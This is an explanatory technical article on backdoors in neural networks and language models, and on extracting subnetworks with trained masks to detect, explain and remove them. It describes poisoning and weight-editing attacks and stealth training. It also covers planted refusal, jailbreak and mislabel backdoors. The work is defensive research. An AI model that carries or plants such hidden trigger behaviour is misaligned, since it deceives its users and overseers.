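# Using sparse subnetwork extraction to expose hidden trigger-conditioned behaviour

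## Backdoors, subnetworks and what a defender can know

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that someone plants in a neural network and that appears only when the input has a certain property, called the trigger. The network's response to the trigger is called the payload. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated the attack in *BadNets* on a network that finds and classifies American traffic signs. They added copies of some stop-sign photographs to the training data, with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on each sign and the label changed to "speed limit". The network classified 89.3% of ordinary signs correctly, compared with 90.0% for one trained on clean data, and it labelled 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled it a speed-limit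 sign with 95% confidence.

A neural network passes its input through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, which are numbers set by training, and turns the sum into its own output, called its activation. Gu and colleagues compared the average activations in a late layer of their traffic-sign networks on clean and triggered images, and found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. They then multiplied the weights leading into these neurons by 20 and retrained the network on Swedish signs, as a customer might. Compared with the unaltered backdoor, the stronger weights lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 45.1% on triggered signs and from 74.9% to 68.3% on clean signs. The larger drop on triggered signs shows that these neurons carried at least part of the backdoor.

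If a trigger makes the network compute something different, a defender may be able to isolate the difference and examine it. Subnetwork extraction tries to do this systematically. The defender finds the smallest part of the network that still produces the same output on suspect inputs, does the same for clean inputs, and compares the two parts. Most defenders have much less to work with than Gu and colleagues, who had made the trigger themselves and could produce as many triggered images as they liked.

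### How a backdoor gets in

The traffic-sign attack used data poisoning, which means planting training examples that pair the trigger with the payload. Language models learn from text collected on the public web, so an attacker may only need to publish poisoned text online. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed in documents where a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100, the attack failed. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens (word fragments). When the researchers poisoned fine-tuning, the shorter training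 that adapts a finished model to a purpose, the outcome again depended more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data.

A supplier who trains or fine-tunes a model for others controls the training procedure as well as the data. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu and Koffas, 2025) describes attacks in which the supplier adds a penalty to the training objective so that the network's internal response to triggered inputs comes to resemble its response to clean ones. Some developers have planted backdoors openly, for research. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of public English-French language models whose developers added 25,600 poisoned samples to the training text for each of two harmless triggers. One trigger, a sequence of three Latin words, makes the models continue an English text in French, and it works 99.3% of the time on the largest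 model.

An attacker can also skip training and edit the weights directly. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) describes hand-designed procedures for doing this, which produced backdoors that worked on more than 96% of triggered inputs across four datasets and four network designs. The skill required has since fallen. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026), general-purpose language models received a target network's weights and a written description of the desired backdoor, but had no training data and were not allowed to run the target. One of the five models, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on all three targets, and the payload appeared on every triggered test input. A successful edit changed six weights in a small digit classifier and 0.02% of the weights in a small language model that sorts news articles. Backdoors made by editing weights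 leave no poisoned examples to find. The same is true of backdoors built into the design of the network itself, for instance through a doctored activation function. This rarer method is described in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme called TrojAI.

### Why ordinary testing misses it

A customer normally tests a model on held-out data and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. The held-out data do not contain the trigger, so the test measures only the behaviour that the attacker took care to preserve. Guessing triggers is hopeless as a general strategy, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences. A tester might not need the exact order of the words, but would still need the words themselves. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching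 Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, shuffled the three Latin words of the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model and found that four of the five other orders still worked at least 96% of the time.

Testers measure a backdoored model by its clean accuracy and its attack success rate. Suppose a traffic-sign network classifies 890 of 1,000 clean test images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 89%. The tester then pastes the yellow square on 200 stop signs, and the network labels 180 of them as speed-limit signs. Its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, is 90%. Both measures are needed because a broken network that labelled everything a speed-limit sign would have an attack success rate of 100%, and only its clean accuracy would reveal the fault. Wang and colleagues therefore also count how often clean inputs from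 other classes are assigned to the attacker's target class, and they measure the response to the trigger both before and after the edit. In the news classifier, the edit raised that response from 0.94% to 100% and lowered clean accuracy from 94.79% to 94.50%.

For language models, researchers must first define what counts as the payload occurring. Much of the research uses a switch to another language, partly because software can recognise it. Souly and colleagues add a third measure, near-trigger accuracy, which is the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally. A precise backdoor scores high on this measure and is harder to find by chance.

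### Subnetworks and masks

A mask is a list that assigns each unit of a network a one, which keeps it, or a zero, which switches it off. The units that remain form a subnetwork. If the units are single weights with values 0.8, −0.02, 0.5 and −1.1, the mask (1, 0, 1, 1) leaves 0.8, 0, 0.5 and −1.1. A network *f* with weights *θ* gives the output *f*(*x*; *θ*) on input *x*, and the subnetwork under mask *m* gives *f*(*x*; *m* ⊙ *θ*), where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. A unit can also be a neuron, a channel (a group of neurons that detect the same pattern at different places in an image), an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a text) or a whole layer. Searching for a mask over these larger units takes less compute, but the result is coarser because a neuron that serves both the backdoor and the normal task must be kept or removed as a whole.

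Frankle and Carbin (2018) note in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that pruning, the permanent removal of units, can eliminate more than 90% of a network's weights without loss of accuracy. Many weights end training close to zero and contribute almost nothing to the sums they enter. They hypothesize that a large network contains from the start a small subnetwork that, trained alone from its original starting values, can match the full network in no more training steps. They found such "winning tickets" at 10 to 20% of the original size or less, and conjectured that large networks are easier to train because they contain more candidate subnetworks.

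Subnetwork extraction for backdoors usually keeps the surviving weights at their trained values, so it does not depend on the lottery ticket hypothesis. However, a network that needs only a tenth of its weights for its normal task has ample room for a backdoor. It also has many idle weights that serve neither the task nor a backdoor, so a defender cannot treat every unit that is unused on clean inputs as part of a backdoor.

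A subnetwork is sufficient for a behaviour if it produces the behaviour alone, and necessary if the behaviour disappears when the subnetwork is removed. Suppose the payload appears on 90% of triggered inputs in the full network. If it still appears on 88% with only the units in the mask *m* active, the subnetwork is close to sufficient. If it appears on 3% with every unit except those active, the subnetwork is close to necessary. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, ran both tests on small language models trained on computer code. For one task, closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it, a subnetwork of 12 units and 9 connections performed almost perfectly. Across their tasks, performance stayed high when they ablated everything outside the extracted subnetwork and fell sharply when they ablated the subnetwork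 itself.

Ablation here meant freezing a unit at its average activation rather than at zero, a value the later layers may never normally receive. The models were also unusual because Gao and colleagues had forced most of the weights to be zero during training. In ordinary models of comparable performance, the extracted subnetworks were about 16 times larger.

A subnetwork can be sufficient for a backdoor without being necessary, as when a network has two separate routes from trigger to payload and either one works alone. A component can also be necessary without being sufficient. Kulumba and colleagues found that in Gaperon the whole signal passes through one position in the text, the last token of the trigger. Corrupting the activations there, at any layer, abolished the switch to French, but it also damaged the model's other abilities. Finding that position therefore does not isolate the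 backdoor.

### What the defender holds

A defender is in the best position with inputs known to contain the trigger, perhaps from an incident. They can then run the model on the same text with and without the trigger and trace where the two computations diverge, or train a mask that keeps only the parts of the model that the triggered behaviour needs. The choice of comparison still matters. Kulumba and colleagues used the trigger's nine tokens in scrambled order as a control, so that odd Latin fragments alone could not explain the difference. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) also compared triggered prompts with ordinary requests for a translation, because a component that responds to both may simply handle French.

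The operator of a deployed system is more likely to have a pool of inputs that may include a few triggered ones, such as a log of user requests, and has to sort the pool before comparing anything. Some methods score each input by how abnormally the model responds to it. STRIP, which Reese and colleagues describe, lays other images over the suspect image and measures how much the predictions vary. They vary a good deal for an ordinary image but less for a triggered one, because a trigger tends to override whatever else is in the picture. Another way to sort the pool is to use subnetworks to look for inputs that depend on unusual parts of the network. A single mask fitted to the whole pool would be less useful, because if one request in a thousand is triggered, the other 999 determine what the mask keeps.

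A developer may have the training set and suspect that part of it is poisoned. The training set is more informative than a log because poisoned examples usually show the payload beside the trigger, as the mislabelled stop signs did. The developer can look for such examples and remove them, or change the training procedure so that poisoned data still produces a clean model. Attackers can counter with clean-label poisoning, which leaves the labels of the poisoned images correct. Scale is another obstacle, and Reese and colleagues consider it practically impossible to validate all the data that a modern system requires.

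Someone who downloads a finished model often has only its weights and some clean data. TrojAI concentrated on this case and built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, to test detectors. Weight analysis and trigger inversion became the dominant approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights. Trigger inversion uses optimisation to search for an input change that pushes clean examples from other classes into one target class, and treats an unusually effective change as a sign of a backdoor. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful method in TrojAI's competitions, but they regard large language models as beyond the reach of traditional detectors because the space of possible texts is so large. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research towards a practical scanner for these models.

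A detector that does well on a benchmark can fail when the attacker trains the backdoored model differently. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) varied only how intensively the attacker trains on the poisoned data. On a hate-speech dataset, one weight-based detector went from catching every backdoored model to catching none.

A defender who has only the weights and clean data can extract the subnetwork the model needs for clean inputs, but has no triggered inputs to compare it against. Pruning defences work within this limit by removing units that look suspicious on clean data, such as neurons that stay inactive on every clean input.

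### Four different goals

Deciding whether a model contains a backdoor means judging the model as a whole, and ordinary faults can mislead that judgement. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI, often because detectors had picked up simple misclassification. Adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to fool a network that nobody has tampered with, look much like backdoor triggers from outside. So do "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a network learns by accident, such as associating cows with grass. A small change to the input that reliably alters the output therefore does not prove that anyone planted a backdoor.

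Flagging an input is a narrower task. An operator who can reject triggered requests as they arrive may keep using a compromised model without knowing how the backdoor works. Explaining the mechanism requires identifying which components recognise the trigger, how the signal travels and what turns it into the payload. Removing the backdoor means producing a model that no longer responds to the trigger and is otherwise as good as before. Of the 17 defences that Xu and Koffas evaluated on image classifiers, five aim to detect compromised models, three aim to detect triggered inputs and nine aim to remove the backdoor. Explanations have come mainly from interpretability research, which studies how networks compute their outputs.

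A feature that reliably detects a backdoor's trigger can be nearly useless for removing the backdoor. Antoun and colleagues studied the Gaperon backdoors with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations into simpler features, only a few of which are active at a time. For the trigger that switches English to German, the best feature in one set of runs distinguished triggered prompts from controls with an F1 score of 0.946, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. But switching off the selected features in those runs lowered the rate of German output by at most two percentage points. For the French trigger, they found features whose removal suppressed much of the switching, so the gap between detection and removal depends on the backdoor and on where one looks.

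Unlike detection, removal also reduces the model's clean accuracy. Reese and colleagues observe that some loss always occurs, and it brings no benefit if the model had no backdoor. If the model did have one, attempted removal may only make the payload rarer or milder, and the defender cannot be certain that nothing remains.

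## Learning a mask that isolates the triggered behaviour

A defender who has triggered inputs can search exhaustively for the smallest mask that still produces the payload only in very small networks, because the number of masks doubles with each added unit. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, which gives about 2 × 10⁴³ possible masks over the heads alone. Mask training instead uses gradient descent, the same method of repeated small adjustments that trains a network's weights. It keeps the weights fixed and adjusts a score for each unit that determines whether the mask keeps that unit.

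### A network small enough to search by hand

A network with three hidden units has only eight masks, so one can check them all. Its inputs *x*₁, *x*₂ and *t* are each 0 or 1, and *t* = 1 is the trigger. The function relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The hidden units and the output *s* are:

*h*₁ = relu(*x*₁), *h*₂ = relu(*x*₂), *h*₃ = relu(*t*)

*s* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ − 5*h*₃

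The network assigns class A if *s* is zero or more and class B if it is negative. Without the trigger, *s* is *x*₁ − *x*₂, so only the input with *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1 is in class B. With the trigger, *s* lies between −6 and −4, so the network puts all four combinations of *x*₁ and *x*₂ in class B, which is the payload.

| Units kept | Clean inputs classified as before (of 4) | Triggered inputs put in class B (of 4) |
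|---|---|---|
| *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ | 4 | 4 |
| *h*₁, *h*₂ | 4 | 1 |
| *h*₁, *h*₃ | 3 | 4 |
| *h*₂, *h*₃ | 3 | 4 |
| *h*₁ | 3 | 0 |
| *h*₂ | 3 | 2 |
| *h*₃ | 3 | 4 |
| none | 3 | 0 |

The smallest subnetwork that handles all the clean inputs is {*h*₁, *h*₂}, while {*h*₃} is enough for the triggered inputs. Removing *h*₃ leaves one triggered input in class B, which is its correct class, so the network behaves normally again. In this network, *h*₃ is both sufficient and necessary for the backdoor and plays no part in the normal task.

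We can choose the mask automatically by minimizing a loss equal to the mask's share of wrong answers plus a penalty *λ* for every unit it keeps. On clean inputs with *λ* = 0.1, the mask {*h*₁, *h*₂} has a loss of 0.2, the lowest of any mask. With *λ* = 0.2, its loss rises to 0.4, and the empty mask has the lowest loss, 0.25, because a network that always answers A is wrong on a quarter of the inputs. If the penalty is too high, the selected mask therefore leaves out the mechanism as well as the idle units.

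### Training the mask

In a larger network, mask training gives each unit *i* a score *z*ᵢ, which can be any number. The sigmoid function turns the score into a mask value between 0 and 1:

*m*ᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*ᵢ))

A score of 2 gives a mask value of 0.88, a score of 0 gives 0.5, and a score of −2 gives 0.12. The method multiplies the unit's output by its mask value, so a small change in the score makes a small change in what the network computes. Gradient descent can then find which direction to move the score. This would not work if mask values could only be 0 or 1, because they could not change by small amounts.

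Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, a method for finding subnetworks in language models, adjust the scores to minimise the following sum:

average over inputs of KL(*p* ‖ *q*) + *λ* Σ *m*ᵢ

Here *p* is the full model's probability distribution over possible outputs and *q* is the subnetwork's. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far *q* is from *p*:

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) log (*p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*))

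The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the full model gives two possible words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a subnetwork that gives 0.8 and 0.2 has a divergence of 0.04, while one that reverses the full model's probabilities has a divergence of 1.76. This first term keeps the subnetwork's predictions close to the full model's. The second term penalises each unit in proportion to its mask value, which pushes units out of the subnetwork. The number *λ* sets the balance between the two terms.

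The result so far is a list of fractions, whereas a subnetwork needs ones and zeros. Rounding at the end can ruin a good solution. In the toy network, a mask value of 0.4 on *h*₃ alone gives *s* = −2 on triggered inputs, so the payload appears. Rounding 0.4 down to 0 switches *h*₃ off, and the payload vanishes. The remedy is to round during training, so that the network always runs with the mask it will end up with:

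*m̂*ᵢ = 1 if *m*ᵢ > 0.5, otherwise 0

But rounding is a step, flat everywhere except at the jump, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the scores would never move. The straight-through estimator gets round this by using the rounded value when the network computes its output and pretending, when it computes the gradient, that no rounding took place. Yu and colleagues write it as:

*m*ᵢ + sg(*m̂*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)

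The operator sg, for "stop gradient", leaves a number unchanged but makes the software treat it as a constant when computing gradients. The two copies of *m*ᵢ cancel in the forward calculation, leaving *m̂*ᵢ, but only the first *m*ᵢ contributes to the gradient.

The straight-through estimator predates its use for masks. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits it to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton and notes that its gradient estimate is biased. The estimate has the right sign for a single layer, but this isn't guaranteed when the gradient passes through several. Training may therefore move a mask score the wrong way, so one has to run the finished subnetwork to check whether it works.

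The toy network shows how the divergence and the penalty interact. Suppose that it gives class B a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(*s*)), that training uses only triggered inputs with *λ* = 0.1, and that all three scores start slightly above zero. The subnetwork is then identical to the full network, so the divergence is zero and does not affect the scores. The penalty lowers all three scores until every unit switches off. The subnetwork now gives class B a probability of 0.5, while the full network gives about 0.99. Raising the mask value of *h*₃ would reduce the divergence at a rate of 2.46, ten times the rate for *h*₂, and raising that of *h*₁ would increase it, so *h*₃ switches back on. With *h*₃ active, the subnetwork matches the full network almost exactly. Raising the mask value of *h*₂ would then reduce the divergence by practically nothing, so the penalty keeps lowering the scores of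 *h*₁ and *h*₂, and both units stay off.

A unit that has switched off can return because the estimator still computes what its output would have contributed. For the same reason, the score of *h*₃ never settles far above the threshold. The penalty lowers the score until the unit switches off, and the divergence then raises it again. In larger models too, the mask at the last training step may not have the best size. Gao and colleagues, who trained masks on their weight-sparse language models in a similar way, found that the final number of units was sometimes far from what the task required, so after training they search for the number that just reaches a target level of performance.

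### Other ways to switch a unit off

Some methods avoid the straight-through estimator by making the mask random. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, draw each mask value from a distribution over −0.1 to 1.1 and clip it to between 0 and 1. This often produces exact zeros and ones, while values in between still supply a gradient. The sparsity penalty is the probability that the unit's mask value is not zero. After training, they keep each unit whose score is above a fixed threshold.

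Haider and colleagues also tested the effect of the penalty's weight, multiplying the penalty by *λ* and the other terms by 1 − *λ*. Performance on ordinary language tasks was stable up to a *λ* of 0.975 for GPT-2 but only up to about 0.85 for Llama-3.2-1B. Beyond those values it fell sharply, much as the toy network's best mask suddenly becomes empty. The best value for a given model varied little between tasks, so a defender might be able to choose *λ* using a known behaviour before looking for a suspected backdoor.

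A more basic choice is what a switched-off unit outputs. Multiplying by the mask value makes it zero. Haider and colleagues object that, with such abnormal values, the search may assemble a new solution from the available parts instead of finding the one the model uses. This is possible because large networks contain many subnetworks, and some of them can do a task that training never assigned to them. Haider and colleagues instead run the model on two nearly identical inputs, such as sentences about a war that started in 1950 and one that started in 1901. A unit that the mask keeps outputs its value for the first sentence, *h*(*x*), and a unit that the mask drops outputs its value for the second, *h*(*x*′):

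*m* · *h*(*x*) + (1 − *m*) · *h*(*x*′)

The dropped units then carry realistic but misleading information, so the mask must keep the units that distinguish the two cases. For a backdoor, the natural pair of inputs would be the same request with and without the trigger.

The training loss can also constrain the network that remains after the subnetwork is removed. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) adds a "completeness" loss to make the subnetwork necessary as well as sufficient. This loss inverts the mask and requires the remaining network to give every possible answer the same probability. A defender instead wants the remaining network to respond to triggered inputs as if the trigger were absent, because a model that answers them at random is also of little use.

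### SafeSeek's two masks

Yu and colleagues build this demand into SafeSeek by training two masks at once. The clean mask should leave a large subnetwork with normal behaviour on all inputs, and the backdoor mask should leave a small one that produces the payload on triggered inputs. Let *F* be the backdoored model, *C* and *B* the clean and backdoor subnetworks, *x* a clean input, *x*ₜ the same input with the trigger, and *y* the payload. With ℓ as a measure of mismatch between outputs, the loss for the clean subnetwork is:

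ℓ(*C*(*x*), *F*(*x*)) + ℓ(*C*(*x*ₜ), *F*(*x*))

Its target on both versions of the input is the model's ordinary answer to the clean version. The loss for the backdoor subnetwork is:

−ℓ(*B*(*x*), *F*(*x*)) + ℓ(*B*(*x*ₜ), *y*)

The second term requires the payload when the trigger is present. The minus sign in front of the first rewards the subnetwork for *not* giving the normal answer to clean inputs, which discourages it from taking in the machinery of ordinary behaviour. A third loss governs size and overlap. With *c*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ as the values of the clean and backdoor masks for unit *i*, and the weights that Yu and colleagues used for neurons, it is:

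Σ [*c*ᵢ*b*ᵢ + 0.5(1 − *c*ᵢ) + 5*b*ᵢ]

A unit that belongs to both subnetworks incurs a penalty of 1 for the overlap. The penalty is 0.5 for dropping a unit from the clean subnetwork and 5 for including one in the backdoor subnetwork. Training therefore favours a clean subnetwork with nearly every unit and a backdoor subnetwork with very few.

To use these formulas, the defender has to know the trigger well enough to add it to any input, know the payload, and have clean inputs to pair with the triggered ones. Yu and colleagues had all three because they had planted the backdoors themselves, but SafeSeek offers no way to discover an unknown backdoor.

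Yu and colleagues tested it on two language models of about 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from Meta and Qwen3-8B from Alibaba. They planted each backdoor by fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned. For this they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains small additional matrices alongside them. There were three backdoors:

- **Refusal:** an invented Latin-sounding phrase at the start of a prompt makes the model refuse to answer.
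- **Jailbreak:** the letters "cf" at a random position make it comply with harmful requests.
- **Mislabel:** rewriting a news item in the style of a poem makes the model misclassify its subject.

Yu and colleagues applied the masks to neurons, which they define broadly as any single output of a weight matrix, in either the attention part of a layer or its MLP block, which processes each position in the text separately. They trained the masks on 100 examples for 100 passes, which took about half an hour. The masks contain far more scores than there were examples, so they could have fitted peculiarities of those examples. The researchers therefore also tested each result out of domain, on a different dataset from the one used to plant the backdoor and train the masks.

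### What removal achieved

The table gives results for the backdoored model before and after Yu and colleagues removed the neurons that the clean mask had dropped. GSM8K is a test of school mathematics, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. All figures are percentages.

| Model and backdoor | Neurons removed | Attack success, in domain | Attack success, out of domain | GSM8K | MMLU |
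|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, refusal | 0.42 | 100.0 → 0.0 | 100.0 → 0.4 | 72.5 → 72.0 | 68.8 → 67.2 |
| Llama, jailbreak | 0.13 | 90.6 → 5.5 | 96.1 → 5.5 | 72.6 → 70.9 | 69.4 → 67.9 |
| Llama, mislabel | 0.14 | 100.0 → 15.2 | 100.0 → 30.1 | 73.8 → 73.3 | 69.7 → 66.4 |
| Qwen, refusal | 0.18 | 98.8 → 1.2 | 99.6 → 5.5 | 80.3 → 86.3 | 75.5 → 75.7 |
| Qwen, jailbreak | 0.13 | 85.6 → 6.3 | 89.5 → 6.3 | 86.1 → 82.8 | 76.1 → 74.6 |
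| Qwen, mislabel | 0.08 | 100.0 → 10.9 | 100.0 → 6.6 | 88.9 → 86.5 | 77.2 → 76.3 |

The refusal backdoor on Llama gives the clearest result. Removing 0.42% of the neurons lowered its out-of-domain attack success rate from 100% to 0.4%. The model also went back to answering questions, which shows that the removal had not simply broken it. On out-of-domain prompts with the trigger, its answers scored 45.5% on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. The backdoored model scored 3.5%, and the original Llama, without the backdoor, scored 44.9%.

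The method slightly reduced the model's other abilities. Yu and colleagues state that the model keeps over 99% of its general utility, which is true of the average over GSM8K, MMLU and HellaSwag. On MMLU alone it kept 97.7%. The model also lost some of what the fine-tuning had legitimately taught it. Its ROUGE score on clean in-domain prompts fell from 80.2% to 72.1%, and for the jailbreak backdoor on Qwen the corresponding score fell from 92.9% to 82.5%.

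The poetry trigger was harder to remove from Llama, where 30.1% of out-of-domain triggered inputs still produced the payload. Unlike "cf" or a set phrase, a style has no fixed location in the text, and the model may detect it from many signs at once. The backdoor subnetwork sizes on Llama fit this explanation, with 8.9% of neurons for the poetry trigger and 1.7% for the other two. But on Qwen the poetry trigger had the smallest subnetwork of the three, at 1.2%, and removal worked much better. Part of the 30.1% may also be unrelated to the backdoor, because Yu and colleagues count any wrong classification as the payload, including errors caused only by the difficulty of classifying news in verse.

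They also repeated the refusal experiment on Llama without the straight-through estimator, and the model collapsed after the removal of only 0.10% of neurons. Its GSM8K score fell from 72.5% to 0.0%, its MMLU score fell to 25.9%, about what guessing among four options gives, and its ROUGE score on triggered inputs was 0.0%. Attack success was 0.0% both in domain and out of domain, the best result of any run, but only because the model as a whole had stopped working. Yu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the mismatch between the fractional mask used in training and the binary one applied afterwards.

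However, a defender with this much information has other options. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned only the neurons of the backdoor subnetwork on clean data and compared this with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. Both methods reduced the attack success rate of Llama's refusal backdoor to 0.0%, with GSM8K scores of 68.4% and 68.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning may therefore be enough if the goal is only to remove a known backdoor. But extraction also locates the units involved, and simply switching off the neurons that the clean mask had dropped preserved more of the model's mathematical ability.

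### Is the backdoor separate from normal abilities?

Yu and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that the backdoor sits in a compact subnetwork "orthogonal to normal abilities". If it did, defenders could cut out that subnetwork without affecting anything else.

The argument depends on the meaning of "sparsity", which in the results is the share of units that a mask switches off. The complete model has a sparsity of 0%, the clean subnetwork for Llama's refusal backdoor 0.42%, and the backdoor subnetwork 98.3%. Confusingly, the abstract's phrase "a backdoor circuit with 0.42% sparsity" refers to the share of units removed from the model. Out of every 10,000 neurons, the backdoor subnetwork therefore keeps about 170, and the clean subnetwork drops 42. Even if all 42 came from the backdoor subnetwork, the other 128, or three quarters of it, would also be in the clean subnetwork.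 The same calculation gives a minimum overlap above 90% for the other five combinations of model and backdoor.

The overlap is larger still in Yu and colleagues' results, where practically all of the backdoor subnetwork lies inside the clean subnetwork. On Llama, the neurons shared by the two subnetworks have a sparsity of 98.30%, which means that 1.70% of all neurons belong to both, and the whole backdoor subnetwork contains only about 1.7%. On Qwen, the sparsity is 93.25%, so 6.75% of neurons are shared, and the backdoor subnetwork contains 6.8%. Yu and colleagues read these high sparsities as a sign that little is shared. The paper's appendix also describes the overlap as minimal, giving sparsities between 91.18% and 98.85% across all three backdoors. If the two subnetworks had little in common, these figures would be close to 100%.

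The neurons whose removal stops the backdoor are therefore mostly not the ones that reproduce it. Allowing for rounding, at most five or six in every 10,000 of Llama's neurons can belong to the backdoor subnetwork but not the clean one, so at least 36 of the 42 removed neurons lie outside the backdoor subnetwork. Yu and colleagues nevertheless treat the two groups as the same, and write that removing one amounts to removing the other. The clean subnetwork contains nearly all of the backdoor subnetwork, which on its own produces the payload on 100% of triggered inputs. Yet the payload does not appear when the clean subnetwork's other neurons are also active.

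One possible explanation is that the backdoor subnetwork works only in isolation, when every other neuron outputs zero and nothing opposes it. Another is that it is an artificial solution of the kind Haider and colleagues warn about, since SafeSeek sets the neurons it switches off to zero and explicitly trains the remainder to produce the payload. Distinguishing between these explanations would require further tests on the subnetwork.

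The overlap does not prove that normal behaviour *needs* the backdoor neurons either. Training pushed the clean subnetwork to keep as many neurons as possible, and on Llama it contains 99.58% of them, so even a random selection would fall almost entirely inside it. The penalties do give a hint of real dependence. For a neuron already in the backdoor subnetwork, sharing adds a penalty of 1 and dropping it from the clean subnetwork adds only 0.5, so neurons that normal behaviour could spare should have tended to leave the clean subnetwork. But a proper test would compare the backdoor subnetwork with the *smallest* subnetwork that clean inputs need, as in the toy example, and SafeSeek never extracts one. Its experiments do establish that a very small set of neurons can be enough to disable a known backdoor with little harm to normal behaviour.

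### How large a unit should be

Yu and colleagues repeated the refusal experiment on Llama with larger units. When they masked only attention heads, they removed 3.61% of the heads, and the payload still appeared on 14.4% of out-of-domain triggered inputs. Masking a mixture of heads and MLP neurons lowered that rate to 1.6%, but also lowered the GSM8K score to 65.1%. Using neurons as the unit throughout gave the best removal. An earlier method from some of the same researchers was limited to attention heads. According to *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues, 2026), switching off about 3% of the heads cut attack success by more than 90% in the best case, but the effect was inconsistent and did not carry over to other types of backdoor.

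Large units are poorly suited to comparisons because most inputs use the same ones. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this overlap in five language models on six ordinary tasks, from addition to science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked the units by estimated influence on the answer and took the top 10%. A task's subnetwork consisted of the units that made the top 10% for at least half of its examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as units, and once with single MLP neurons, of which there are roughly 300 to 1,000 times as many.

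The selected heads and blocks were consistent across examples. A median of 88.6% of those selected for each example belonged to the task's subnetwork under one method of estimating influence, and 78.4% under another. But the subnetworks for different tasks were so similar that ablating another task's subnetwork reduced accuracy almost as much as ablating the task's own. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one estimate and 5.4 with the other. In one Llama model, 17 units belonged to the subnetworks of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks, which probably do general work that any task depends on.

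Single neurons showed the reverse pattern. Ablating a task's own neurons did 27 to 29 points more damage than ablating another task's, but only about 4% of the neurons selected for each example recurred across the task. Features from sparse autoencoders, which Li and Subramani tried on one model, behaved much like neurons.

If a defender compares suspect inputs with clean ones, a mask over heads and blocks might therefore pick out nearly the same subnetwork for both, whether or not the model has a backdoor. A mask over neurons is more likely to differ between them, but it may also differ between two batches of clean inputs. SafeSeek reduces this variation by training one mask on all its examples together instead of one for each. A backdoor may also be more consistent than an ordinary task because all its inputs share a trigger and often a payload, but Li and Subramani did not test backdoors.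 They also ranked units by estimated influence instead of training masks. Gao and colleagues compared the two approaches on their own models and found that trained masks gave much smaller subnetworks for the same performance.

Haider and colleagues train masks for blocks, heads and neurons simultaneously, so they don't have to choose a single size of component. Each level has its own penalty, and everything inside a block or head is switched off if that block or head's own mask is zero. On a task where GPT-2 predicts a plausible year for the end of a war, this removed half of the MLP blocks and more than 80% of the neurons in them, with an accuracy of 99.2%.

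A mask can also cover the connections between units, as in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024). Unlike a mask over units, this shows the route information takes. But the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of units, so in practice the units have to be large. On the same GPT-2 task, edge pruning kept every MLP block. In Haider and colleagues' comparison, it also took about 46 minutes and 33 gigabytes of memory, while their own method took 6 minutes and 6 gigabytes. A mask can instead cover individual weights, but a neuron stays active until the mask has removed all its incoming weights, so the resulting subnetwork may be hard to interpret.

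Masiak and colleagues choose which units to search before they train the backdoor into the model. Their method, TopKLoRA, is a variant of LoRA in which only the few added units with the largest activations may act on each token. The original weights stay frozen, so anything the model learns from poisoned data must be learned in the added units. The researchers fine-tuned three small models on 10,500 examples, 500 of which paired a trigger tag with a hateful payload. They then ranked the added units by how much each accounted for the difference between triggered and clean prompts, and looked for the smallest set of top-ranked units that was both necessary and sufficient for the triggered behaviour. When units were added to every layer of gemma-2-2b, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, this set contained a median of 3.4% of them, compared with 41.2% for ordinary LoRA. The size of a backdoor's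 subnetwork therefore depends partly on the fine-tuning method.

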